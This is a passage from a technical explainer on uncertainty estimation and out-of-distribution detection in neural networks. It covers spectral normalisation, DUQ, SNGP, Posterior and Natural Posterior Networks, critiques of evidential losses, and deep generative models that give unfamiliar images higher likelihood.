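Each multiplication strengthens the component of the vector along the direction that W stretches most. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, starting halfway between the axes gives an estimate of 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. The weights change little between training steps, so implementations reuse u from the previous step and need only about one round per step. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so the true norm can end up slightly above c.

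Spectral normalisation alone gives only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from skip connections, which LeNet and VGG-16 lacked in the Dirty-MNIST test.

Most branches also contain more than one weight matrix, and their stretch factors multiply. Two layers with a limit of 0.5 each give a branch limit of 0.25, but two with a limit of 3 give 9. Batch normalisation can also increase the stretch, because it divides each channel of a layer's output by that channel's standard deviation and then multiplies it by a learned scale. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the scale is 1, the channel's differences grow tenfold, and a branch with a nominal limit of 0.5 may stretch distances by a factor of 5. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) treats c as a setting to tune, partly because of this effect.

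Smith and colleagues report that earlier work on these methods typically used values of c between 3 and 6. The lower bound then guarantees nothing, because any c of 1 or more permits the branch g(x) = −x, which cancels the bypass and sends every input to zero. With c = 3 and ten blocks, the upper bound is about a million. These networks therefore violate the theorem's assumptions in two ways, because c is too large and because they lose dimensions, so the theorem can't explain any protection they have against collapse.

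### The gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues had tried a different constraint a few months before Liu, Lin and colleagues. Their method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1 )²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, K_c(x) is the network's output for class c, and the gradient ∇ₓ describes how the summed outputs respond to small changes in the input. The penalty is two-sided because it grows when the gradient is either longer or shorter than one. A one-sided version, λ · max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1), only limits how sensitive the network can become. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the network remained certain in places far from the data with the one-sided penalty but not with the two-sided one.

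They rightly call their explanation of this result speculative, and the case for the penalty rests on experiments. A function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂ has a gradient of length one everywhere, so it would incur no penalty. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the penalty acts on only one direction out of 3,072, and the network can ignore the rest. Training also applies the penalty only at training inputs, not in the regions where unfamiliar inputs might fall.

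The penalty also slows training. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds with it and 27 without, while five ordinary softmax networks took 105 seconds in total. Liu, Lin and colleagues write that the easiest way to keep a residual block's gradient at length one is to shrink its branch to zero, which leaves only the skip connection.

Reports differ on how well DUQ trains on larger tasks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts to train it to reasonable quality on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, and on ImageNet. The paper attributes the failures to the penalty and uses spectral normalisation instead. Liu, Lin and colleagues did train DUQ on CIFAR-100, reaching 78.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network, so the penalty seems workable but hard to tune. Mukhoti and colleagues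 chose spectral normalisation for DDU because it is faster and trains more stably.

### DUQ's output layer

Features that preserve distances are of little use if the output layer ignores them. A softmax layer responds to an input's position relative to the class boundaries, which is why the point (8,0) in the two-class example got an almost certain prediction. DUQ replaces this layer with radial basis functions, which depend only on the distance from a centre. Each class has a centre e_c, called its centroid, and a weight matrix W_c. The output for class c is

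K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2mσ²) )

where m is the number of coordinates in the centroid and σ is a length scale. K_c is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 in their image experiments. An input that differs from the centroid by 0.1 in every coordinate then gets K_c = 0.61, and one that differs by 0.3 gets 0.01.

The network predicts the class with the largest K_c. Its uncertainty is 1 − max_c K_c in the notation of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). Unlike softmax probabilities, the K_c values need not add up to one, so they can all be close to zero when no class fits the input.

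Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss draws each example towards its own centroid and pushes it away from the rest. The centroids themselves follow a running average of their classes' transformed features, W_c f(x). At each step the old average keeps a weight of between 0.99 and 0.999. With 0.99, a batch of examples loses half its influence after about 69 further batches. Earlier networks of this kind were hard to train because their centroids were unstable and their gradients vanished, and van Amersfoort and colleagues credit the running average and the loss with solving these problems. They also penalise large network weights, since the loss would otherwise keep driving the centroids apart.

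The separate matrices W_c are also meant to prevent collapse. Each W_c can remove features that are irrelevant to its class, so f is less likely to discard them during training. But an unfamiliar input still gets a K_c close to 1 if it differs from the training data only in directions that W_c removes.

DUQ measures how far an input is from typical training examples, not how many examples lie nearby. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* describes DUQ as learning a mixture density in feature space, and DUQ's score does rank inputs in the same way as a round Gaussian around the nearest centroid, measured after applying W_c. However, every class has one centroid and the same width, whether it has fifty training examples or five thousand. Adding ten examples at a centroid would leave K_c unchanged if the features stayed the same.

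The score also doesn't distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. When an input has each of two labels half the time, the loss is lowest when both outputs are 0.5. An unfamiliar input at the same distance from a single centroid also gets 0.5. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to tell the two cases apart.

### SNGP's output layer

Liu, Lin and colleagues' Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process that replaces the usual output layer. It is designed so that uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data, a property called distance awareness.

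The Gaussian process is a prior over the functions that turn features into logits. Its kernel is

k(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2 )

so the logits of two inputs vary together when their features are close and are almost independent when they are far apart. After training, the average logit far from all examples returns to zero, which corresponds to equal class probabilities, and its variance returns to the value that it had before any data.

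An exact calculation has to invert a matrix with one row and one column per training example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion entries. SNGP avoids this with random features. It draws a matrix W from a standard normal distribution and a vector b uniformly between 0 and 2π, keeps both fixed, and computes

φ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(Wz + b)

where D is the number of random features, 1,024 in the experiments of Liu, Lin and colleagues. The product φ(z)ᵀφ(z′) approximates k(z, z′). To see why, let w be one row of W and b its offset. Averaged over b, 2 cos(wᵀz + b) cos(wᵀz′ + b) equals cos(wᵀ(z − z′)). Averaging that over normally distributed w gives exactly exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2).

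A logit is now φ(z)ᵀβ, with one weight vector β per class, so the Gaussian process has become a linear model with a normal prior on β. Ordinary training finds the best value of β. The Laplace approximation then treats the uncertainty around that value as a Gaussian whose covariance Σ follows from the curvature of the loss:

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, where φ_i is the random-feature vector of the i-th example and p_i is the probability that the trained model gives to the class in question for that example. SNGP accumulates this matrix in the last pass through the training data. For a new input, the logit's variance is v = φ(z)ᵀ Σ φ(z). To get class probabilities, SNGP can average the softmax over sampled logits. As a shortcut, Liu, Padhy and colleagues instead divide each logit by √(1 + πv/8) before the softmax.

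Suppose that n training examples have exactly the same features as the new input, that φ has length one, and that p_i = 0.5 for every example. Then v = 1/(1 + n/4), which is 1 with no examples, 0.5 with four and about 0.01 with four hundred, much as we would expect from a measure that counts nearby examples. But if the model is confident and p_i = 0.99, each example adds only 0.0099 to the denominator instead of 0.25, and v is still 0.20 with four hundred examples. The variance therefore differs from feature density because it depends on how ambiguous the nearby examples are as well as how many there are.

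If v is at most 1, the shortcut divides the logits by no more than 1.18, so the variance alone can't make a confident prediction uncertain. Most of the uncertainty far from the data therefore has to come from the average logits, which fall to zero there. Liu, Padhy and colleagues add an adjustable amplitude that can increase the variance's effect. They also found periodic ripples in a one-dimensional test, because cosines repeat and the approximate kernel never settles at exactly zero.

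The formal definition of distance awareness does not describe this layer well. Liu, Padhy and colleagues define the distance from an input to the training data as the average distance to all training examples. If half the examples are at −1 and half at 1 on a line, the average distance is 1 everywhere between them, so the middle of the gap counts as being as familiar as the training points. Liu, Lin and colleagues use the average squared distance, which is lowest in the middle of the gap. The Gaussian process does better than either definition because its kernel gives weight mainly to nearby examples. Its variance rises inside the gap if the gap is wide compared with the kernel's length scale.

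Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), from *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), also puts a Gaussian process on top of a constrained feature extractor and trains the two together, an approach known as deep kernel learning. DUE summarises the training data with a small set of learned locations, called inducing points, whereas SNGP uses random features. According to the paper, DUE needs no pretraining and no more computation than an ordinary softmax network. In their one-dimensional test, Liu, Padhy and colleagues found that such a model's predictions far from the data depended on where the inducing points lay and did not return to the prior, though they add that newer versions may have fixed this.

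### Which distances survive

All of these constraints depend on the choice of d, the distance between inputs. Spectral normalisation controls Euclidean distance, which for images is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. This distance need not match how much the images differ in meaning. Shifting a 32 × 32 chequerboard of black (0) and white (1) pixels by one pixel changes all 1,024 values, a distance of 32, although a person would hardly notice. Changing ten pixels from 0 to 1 to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 gives a distance of only about 3.2.

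Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually preserves semantically meaningful distance, not distance between pixels. They say the upper bound suppresses reactions to meaningless changes and the lower bound preserves reactions to meaningful ones. But the bounds don't distinguish between the two kinds of change. If d is pixel distance, the lower bound requires a larger minimum change in the features for the shifted chequerboard than for the altered digit. If d is a distance in meaning, this objection no longer applies, but spectral normalisation no longer guarantees the bounds, because limiting a matrix's spectral norm limits only Euclidean stretching.

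Image classifiers also need some collapse to generalise. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use convolutional networks because these respond similarly wherever an object appears in an image. They make the same point about the input (1, 1000). If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about the abnormal value. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training data look the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

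Convolutional ResNets shrink an image by filtering it and then dropping pixels, for example every second one. This preserves coarse patterns, such as large shapes and broad areas of light and dark, but fine patterns vanish or turn into false coarse ones. Smith and colleagues proved that a residual block with c below 1 preserves distances between blurred versions of its inputs if the inputs differ mainly in their coarse patterns.

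They checked the condition and the conclusion separately on networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. For the condition, they measured whether coarse patterns dominate the images and feature maps themselves, and found that they do in 86% of the input images but in only 18% to 54% of the intermediate feature maps. For the conclusion, they tested whether the branch shrinks coarse differences, which the theorem's main step requires so that the branch cannot cancel what the bypass carries. It did in every case tested with c below 1, and in at least 92% of cases in each block with c at 3 or 6.

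These results support the idea that ResNets keep coarse differences, but they suggest that spectral normalisation contributes little. Even in networks trained without it, the branch shrank coarse differences in every case in three of the four blocks and in 86% of cases in the other. The test also compared images from the dataset the network had learned from, so it did not measure whether an unfamiliar image stays apart from familiar ones. When Smith and colleagues searched for counterexamples, they found image pairs that collapsed despite large coarse differences. Adding a blurring filter after every block prevented this but greatly reduced accuracy.

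Mukhoti and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that spectral normalisation leads to bi-Lipschitz features, but it supports only the narrower claim that ResNets tend to keep coarse differences between ordinary images. Dirty-MNIST is a favourable test because clothing and digits differ coarsely. If an X-ray is unusual only because of a hairline fracture, the network may lose that fine detail before density is measured.

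## Why does it matter that the density integrates to one?

A detector that only ranks inputs works equally well with any multiple of a density. The integral matters when a method treats the density as a number of observations and weighs it against a prior, because 20 observations and 2,000 then lead to different predictions. Requiring the density to integrate to one limits the total number of observations the method can distribute across inputs.

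### Dirichlet updating

Take first a variable with C possible values and no inputs, such as a die that may be loaded. Its probabilities p = (p_1, …, p_C) are unknown, and a Dirichlet distribution Dir(α_1, …, α_C) describes how plausible each combination of probabilities is. Updating it only requires addition. If value c has a prior count of b_c and then turns up n_c times, its new count is α_c = b_c + n_c. With α_0 for the sum of all the counts, the mean and variance of each probability are

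p̄_c = α_c / α_0

Var(p_c) = p̄_c (1 − p̄_c) / (α_0 + 1)

For a coin with a prior count of 1 on each side, the mean probability of heads is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. After 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.01. The aleatoric uncertainty, described by the mean, is the same as before, but the epistemic uncertainty, described by the total count α_0, is almost gone.

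Counting like this doesn't work for a classifier, because inputs rarely repeat. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that there is usually at most one label per input, so any estimate has to assume that labels at nearby inputs are informative too.

### Networks that output the counts

Prior Networks and evidential networks output the counts α_1, …, α_C directly for each input. Malinin and Gales train Prior Networks to match target counts. For a training example, the target is a large number, such as 100, for the correct class and 1 for every other class. For a separate set of OOD examples, the target is 1 for every class. Sensoy and colleagues train evidential networks without OOD examples. Their loss is the squared error of the class probabilities (the Brier score), averaged over the Dirichlet distribution,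 plus a penalty that grows as the distribution becomes more concentrated.

Both methods control the counts only at the inputs they train on. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) object in *Posterior Network* that a Prior Network's counts, summed over all possible inputs, have no upper limit and can far exceed the number of training examples. If a network computes each count as the exponential of a logit, and the logits in the two-class example are 4 − 2x and 2x − 4, the total count rises from about 55 at the class mean (4,0) to about 163,000 at the remote point (8,0).

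Charpentier and colleagues tested for this problem with networks trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then gave the networks images with values from 0 to 255. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), with a maximum of 100. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and random guessing gives a score equal to the percentage of test inputs that are familiar.

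A Prior Network trained with clothing as its OOD examples scored 100 on clothing and 78 on handwritten Japanese characters, but only 9 on the characters with the larger pixel values. If the characters outnumbered the digits five to one, as the sizes of the datasets suggest, 9 is about the lowest possible score, which would mean the network gave almost all of these images more evidence than it gave the digits.

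### Posterior Network

Charpentier and colleagues' method, Posterior Network (PostNet), computes the counts from densities. An encoder turns the input x into a feature vector z, with six coordinates by default. For each class c, a normalising flow then estimates the density p(z | c) of that class's training features.

A normalising flow starts from a simple density p_0, such as a standard Gaussian, and reshapes it with invertible functions. If g carries a feature vector z back to the Gaussian's space, the density at z is

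p(z | c) = p_0(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|

The determinant measures how much g stretches volume around z. Including it ensures that the density integrates to one, whatever its shape. PostNet mostly uses radial flows, which push points towards or away from a centre and have only about 80 parameters per class.

With N_c training examples in class c, the pseudo-count, the Dirichlet parameter and the predicted class probability are

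β_c = N_c · p(z | c)

α_c = 1 + β_c

p̄_c = (1 + β_c) / (C + Σ_k β_k)

The 1 is the prior count for each class. The prior counts hardly matter where the densities are high, so the prediction there approaches the class probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for these densities. Where the densities are all close to zero, every class gets a probability of about 1/C.

Training adjusts the encoder and the flows together. The loss for an example with label y is

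ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_y) − λ · H(Dir(α))

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The first two terms are the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution of class probabilities (the appendix of the PostNet paper prints them with their signs reversed). H is the distribution's entropy, and subtracting it rewards a spread-out distribution. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵ and report that changing it had fairly little effect on the results.

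The cross-entropy part falls as the evidence grows, even if the mean prediction stays the same. With two classes and counts of 1 and 1, it equals 1. With counts of 11 and 11, it is 0.72, and as the counts grow equally, it approaches log 2, or about 0.69. The loss therefore pushes pseudo-counts up at the training inputs.

### The certainty budget

An unconstrained network could respond by raising its counts everywhere. PostNet can't do this in feature space, because each density integrates to one:

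∫ N_c · p(z | c) dz = N_c

Adding up the classes gives N, the size of the training set. This fixed total is the certainty budget. If training raises the density around familiar features, it has to fall elsewhere, so the network can learn to give low evidence to unfamiliar features without seeing any OOD examples.

Suppose that each class in the two-class example has 5,000 training examples and that the flows have recovered the two Gaussians exactly.

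| Point | Softmax probability of second class | Total pseudo-count | PostNet's probability of second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 0.9997 | 796 | 0.998 |
| (2,0) | 0.5 | 215 | 0.5 |
| (8,0) | nearly 1 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| (2,6) | 0.5 | 0.000003 | 0.5 |

At (8,0) the softmax gives one class almost all the probability, but the densities add only about a quarter of an observation for the second class. The two prior counts outweigh it, so the predicted probabilities stay close to even.

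The budget limits how much of feature space can have high counts. If N is 10,000, the region where the total pseudo-count is at least 100 can have a volume of at most 100, since a larger region would exceed the budget. But the budget doesn't limit the count at any particular point, because a density that integrates to one can still have a tall, narrow peak far from all the data. Low evidence in unfamiliar regions therefore also depends on how well the flow fits the training features.

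### Removing parts of PostNet

Charpentier and colleagues removed or changed parts of PostNet and repeated their tests on two small datasets. The inputs are 49 measurements of a motor's current in Sensorless Drive and 18 measurements of an image patch in Segment. Each test used classes left out of training as the OOD inputs, which were two of the eleven classes in Sensorless Drive and the class "sky" in Segment. The OOD columns below give the AUC-PR of the total evidence α_0.

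| Version | Sensorless Drive: accuracy | Sensorless Drive: OOD | Segment: accuracy | Segment: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PostNet | 98.0 | 88.7 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| No flows | 55.4 | 31.2 | 93.1 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy loss | 96.6 | 82.6 | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| Flows added to a trained encoder | 98.4 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| The same, without batch normalisation | 15.1 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 58.4 |

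Removing the flows hurts OOD detection most. On Sensorless Drive the network also stopped classifying well, so the drop in detection there may have several causes. The comparison is cleaner on Segment, where accuracy fell by only three points while the AUC-PR fell from 98 to 35. The loss function matters much less. Adding flows to an already trained encoder gave the best detection of all on Segment but was clearly worse on Sensorless Drive.

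Charpentier and colleagues conclude that normalised densities are important for telling familiar from out-of-distribution inputs. But they compare a model that has a density with one that has none, which doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation. A version with the same flows but a freely learned multiplier for each class would have tested that effect more directly.

Normalisation alone is not enough for good out-of-distribution detection. Gaussian mixtures integrate to one, as flows do, but mixtures of six Gaussians per class reached an AUC-PR of only 61 on Sensorless Drive. Detection was also worse with 32 feature dimensions than with 6 or 10.

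### Natural Posterior Network

PostNet needs one flow per class, so its cost grows with the number of classes. Its densities also have to provide the class probabilities, which is the double job that Mukhoti and colleagues advise against giving to a single mixture. Natural Posterior Network (NatPN), which Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, introduced as its successor, separates the two jobs. A linear layer and a softmax compute class probabilities χ_c, and a single flow p(z), fitted to the features of all classes together, sets the amount of evidence:

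n = N_H · p(z)

α_c = 1 + n · χ_c

The same scheme extends beyond classification. When the network predicts a real number, χ describes a normal distribution, and when it predicts a count, such as the bicycles hired in an hour, χ describes a Poisson distribution. The prediction is always an average of a fixed prior and the network's output, weighted by the prior evidence and n respectively.

In PostNet the budget is the number of training examples, whereas NatPN's budget, N_H, depends on the number of feature dimensions, H. Charpentier and colleagues found that scaling the budget with H helped the density cover the larger volumes of higher-dimensional spaces. The standard Gaussian shows why this may be necessary. Its peak density is (2π)^(−H/2), so each extra dimension divides it by about 2.5. With a budget of 50,000, the pseudo-count at the peak is about 200 in six dimensions but 0.02 in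 sixteen, where the prior would outweigh the data everywhere. Raising N_H corrects this, but the pseudo-count n is then no longer a number of training examples.

NatPN also has a theorem about inputs far from the data. For almost any input, the evidence n falls to zero as the input is multiplied by larger and larger factors. The encoder must use ReLU functions, which make it linear within each of finitely many regions. Far enough out, the growing input stays in one region, so its features move off to infinity along a straight line. Because the density integrates to one, it must fall to zero along almost every such line if its slope is bounded. The theorem also requires the encoder's matrix in each region to have independent rows, so that no feature is constant or redundant.

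The theorem is less useful for pictures, because pixel values can't grow without limit. It fits the test with pixel values from 0 to 255, where a NatPN trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUC-PR of 95. But it doesn't apply to ordinary photographs of house numbers, on which the same network reached 78. It also doesn't cover inputs that grow in a direction the encoder ignores, because their features don't change.

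### When a constant factor changes the result

Within one model, the AUROC of α_0 would be the same with a budget of 50 or 50,000. So once the density is fixed, normalisation can't improve how inputs are ranked by evidence, though it can affect which density training produces.

A constant factor does change predictions that combine evidence with a prior, and it can change how they rank inputs by confidence. Suppose there are ten classes and the prior adds one pseudo-count to each. Input A has 20 pseudo-counts of evidence, all for one class, and input B has 60, split equally between two classes. The largest class probability is 21/30, or 0.70, for A and 31/70, or 0.44, for B. If the evidence for both inputs is 64 times smaller and the prior stays the same, the largest probability is 0.127 for A and 0.134 for B, so B's prediction is now more confident. B's larger total matters more than A's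 agreement on one class when evidence is scarce, but not when it is plentiful.

The combined prediction can also detect OOD inputs better than α_0. Charpentier and colleagues tested PostNet with four encoders, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD inputs. The largest class probability detected the house numbers better than α_0 with all four. With a small convolutional network, the AUC-PR was 72 for the largest class probability and 58 for α_0. With a ResNet, it was 80 and 72.

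The size of the evidence also matters when several models are combined. An ensemble of NatPNs adds up its members' evidence, so a member that outputs ten times as much has ten times the influence. Charpentier and colleagues present this as a series of Bayesian updates, one per member. But if the members all trained on the same images, the sum counts those images several times. Five networks that each output evidence equal to 20 observations give a total of 100 from the same data. The ensemble did perform better in their tests, raising the AUC-PR of the evidence on house numbers from 78 to 83, but its total still isn't a count of independent observations.

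### A budget for features, not for inputs

PostNet's budget limits the total over feature vectors but not the total over inputs, the quantity Charpentier and colleagues criticised in Prior Networks.

In the example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, a network keeps the measurement x₁ and discards x₂, so its feature is z = x₁. With a standard Gaussian density over z and 10,000 training examples, the pseudo-count at z = 1 is about 2,420. The inputs (1, 0), (1, 1000) and (1, 1,000,000) all get this count. The pseudo-count integrates to exactly 10,000 over z, but to infinity over all pairs (x₁, x₂). A correctly normalised density therefore gives high confidence to every input that the network maps to familiar features.

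Neither PostNet nor NatPN constrains its encoder to prevent this. Both compress the input into few dimensions, and neither uses spectral normalisation. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that if NatPN learns to classify shapes and its features contain no information about colour, it will probably miss a change of colour. They accept this as a task-dependent definition of OOD.

### The units of the features

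PostNet's pseudo-count, N_c · p(z | c), is measured in examples per unit of volume in feature space, so its value depends on the unit chosen.

Suppose there are ten classes, six feature dimensions and 5,000 training examples per class. An input lies at the peak of its class's density, where the other classes have almost no density. The class's density is a standard Gaussian, so its peak is (2π)⁻³, or 0.00403, and the pseudo-count is 5,000 × 0.00403 = 20.2. The predicted probability of the class is (1 + 20.2)/(10 + 20.2), or 0.70.

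If we multiply all the features by 2 and refit the density, every point has the same neighbours as before, but six-dimensional volumes are 2⁶ = 64 times larger, so the density is 64 times lower. Halving the features instead makes the density 64 times higher.

| Scale of the features | Pseudo-count at the peak | Predicted class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1,290 | 0.99 |
| Original | 20.2 | 0.70 |
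| Doubled | 0.315 | 0.13 |

With doubled features, the network is barely more confident at the centre of a class than it would be with no data, when the probability is 0.10. In six dimensions, a typical training example has a squared distance of about 6 from the centre at the original scale, which makes the density lower than at the centre by a factor of e³, or about 20. Even at that scale, the example therefore gets a pseudo-count of 1.0 and a class probability of only 0.18.

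The number of training examples and the arrangement of the data are the same in all three rows, so we can't use either to decide which row is right. Stretching the space in the same way everywhere can change the density values but not the ranking of inputs by density, even if the stretching is stronger in some directions than in others. Stretching that varies from place to place can also change the ranking.

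PostNet partly solves this problem with a batch normalisation layer after the encoder. The layer rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of training examples, so doubling the encoder's outputs no longer has an effect. Charpentier and colleagues added it to stabilise training, and suggest that it helps the features fall where the flows have some density. This probably explains the ablation in which accuracy dropped to 15.1% with nine classes and 18.9% with six, close to guessing. If the features lie far outside the region the flows cover, all the pseudo-counts are near zero and every class keeps roughly its prior count.

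Batch normalisation sets a unit, but this unit may not be the right one for counting examples. It also applies to all classes together, so each class can still form a cluster much narrower than 1. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the peak pseudo-count in the example rises by a factor of 10⁶, to about 20 million, far more than the 50,000 examples in the whole training set. The density still integrates to one, because the cluster occupies very little volume. Training can also change the units through the learned scale that usually follows batch normalisation.

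The number of classes also matters, because PostNet adds a prior count for each. With 1,000 classes, a pseudo-count of 20 would give a probability of only 21/1,020, or about 0.02. This may have contributed to PostNet's poor results on ImageNet in *probly*, the 2026 benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, although they didn't test that explanation.

### Can a loss teach a network how much it knows?

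The pseudo-counts depend on the loss as well as on the density and its units, and the loss has drawn separate criticism. Ordinary classifiers can learn class probabilities from labels because suitable losses are lowest, on average, at the true probabilities. Bengs and colleagues asked whether a network can learn to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty by minimizing a similar loss. They required, at minimum, that uncertainty fall on average as examples accumulate and that the predicted distribution converge to the true class probabilities with unlimited data.

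Averaging cross-entropy or the Brier score over a Dirichlet distribution fails the first requirement. Both losses are convex, so spreading the distribution out around its mean can only raise the average loss. If seven of ten coin tosses land heads, the loss is lowest when the distribution puts all its mass on a heads probability of 0.7, and the same is true after ten million tosses in the same proportions.

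PostNet's entropy term is meant to counteract this, but Bengs and colleagues prove that it doesn't solve the problem. The distribution never converges to the truth if the term's weight λ is too large, and it starts at or near complete certainty if λ is too small.

For cross-entropy, the best distribution can be calculated directly. Let f_c be the proportion of labels at some input that belong to class c. If a network could choose any distribution Q there, the loss would be lowest for

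Q(p) ∝ Π_c p_c^(f_c/λ)

which is a Dirichlet distribution with counts 1 + f_c/λ. The proportions f_c add up to one, so the evidence beyond the prior is always 1/λ, whether there were ten examples or ten million. With PostNet's λ of 10⁻⁵, it is 100,000. With λ = 1, it is a single observation.

Bengs and colleagues also simulated a fair coin, using the Brier score. They measured the entropy of the best distribution on a scale from 0, for complete certainty, to 9.97, for a uniform distribution. With λ = 10⁻⁵ the entropy was 0 at every sample size from 10 to 100,000. With λ = 0.1 it fell from 7.4 to 1.6 over the same range, and with λ = 10 it fell from 9.96 to 4.9.

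The falling values look better than the theory allows. They seem to depend mainly on the number of tosses divided by λ, since 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 tosses with λ = 10 both gave 6.53. This would happen if the simulation applied the entropy term once to the whole sample, instead of once per toss as in PostNet's loss. Either way, the uncertainty at a given sample size depends on λ, which someone has to choose.

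Two later papers reached similar conclusions. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analysed such losses for classification, regression and counts. They found that the losses may not single out one answer and that training may not converge to it, and concluded that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is relative, not absolute. Jiménez and colleagues summarise this work as showing that regularisation tightly controls the estimates. A value may then help to compare two inputs, but it doesn't measure how many observations a prediction rests on.

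Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, stress that the learned uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data. They argue that these methods work better as energy-based OOD detectors than as measures of uncertainty. When the counts are exponentials of logits, log α_0 is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is the negative energy from Liu, Owens and colleagues. In their view, the methods detect OOD inputs well despite poor uncertainty estimates, so good detection isn't evidence that the estimates are good.

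### How much of this applies to density-based counts

Bengs and colleagues name PostNet's loss, so their criticism isn't limited to older methods. But their theorems assume the network can output any distribution at a single input, whereas PostNet's counts at different inputs are linked because they come from densities and share a budget.

Requiring the density to integrate to one does little to limit the pseudo-counts at the training inputs. The constraint fixes the total probability but doesn't limit the density at a point, so the encoder can move a class's features closer together and the flow can raise their pseudo-counts towards whatever values minimise the loss. In the extreme case of coin tossing, every toss has the same feature vector, and a sufficiently flexible density can give it any pseudo-count, however few tosses there were.

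The criticism is weaker far from the training data, where the loss is never evaluated and the low evidence comes from the density. The theorems don't show that a normalised density will fail to decrease there. The factor N_c also gives some of the right behaviour, because doubling the training set doubles every pseudo-count if the encoder and the flows stay the same. Retraining can change both, so the complete method doesn't guarantee this doubling.

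One reply is to fit the density separately. NatPN trains its flow to maximise the likelihood of the features before the joint training and again afterwards, with everything else fixed. The final density then describes where the training features lie, although the evidential loss still helped to shape those features. The criticism of evidential losses doesn't apply to DDU, which trains its classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and fits the Gaussians afterwards. Turning DDU's density into a count would still require choosing units and a prior.

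Bengs and colleagues limit their formal results to the losses proposed so far and don't rule out a better one. They suspect that a prior is unavoidable, because labels carry information about class probabilities but there is no true level of epistemic uncertainty to learn from. Shen and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the model itself. In their tests, this made the estimates more faithful and improved results on practical tasks, but required more computation.

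## Why can an unfamiliar input have a higher density than a familiar one?

Researchers who use density scores expect unfamiliar inputs to have low density. In 1994, Bishop proposed using a density model of the inputs to decide when a network should not make a prediction. Researchers could test this expectation on images once they had good generative models, which learn the distribution of a set of images well enough to produce new ones. Many of these models also compute a density for any image, called its likelihood.

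### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalising flow for images, on one dataset at a time and computed the likelihood of test images from other datasets. They reported the likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of pixel values in an image, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

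| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 1.262 |

A model trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 test images. The average gap was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. Averaged on a log scale, the density of a house-number image was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a test image. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few extreme images. A detector that flags low-density inputs does worse than guessing on this pair of datasets.

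The effect runs in one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gave them a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that a model trained on celebrity portraits (CelebA) gave house numbers a higher likelihood than portraits, and that a model trained on ImageNet gave both house numbers and CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than ImageNet images. The effect also appeared in two other kinds of model, the PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it, and the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short vector and decodes it again.

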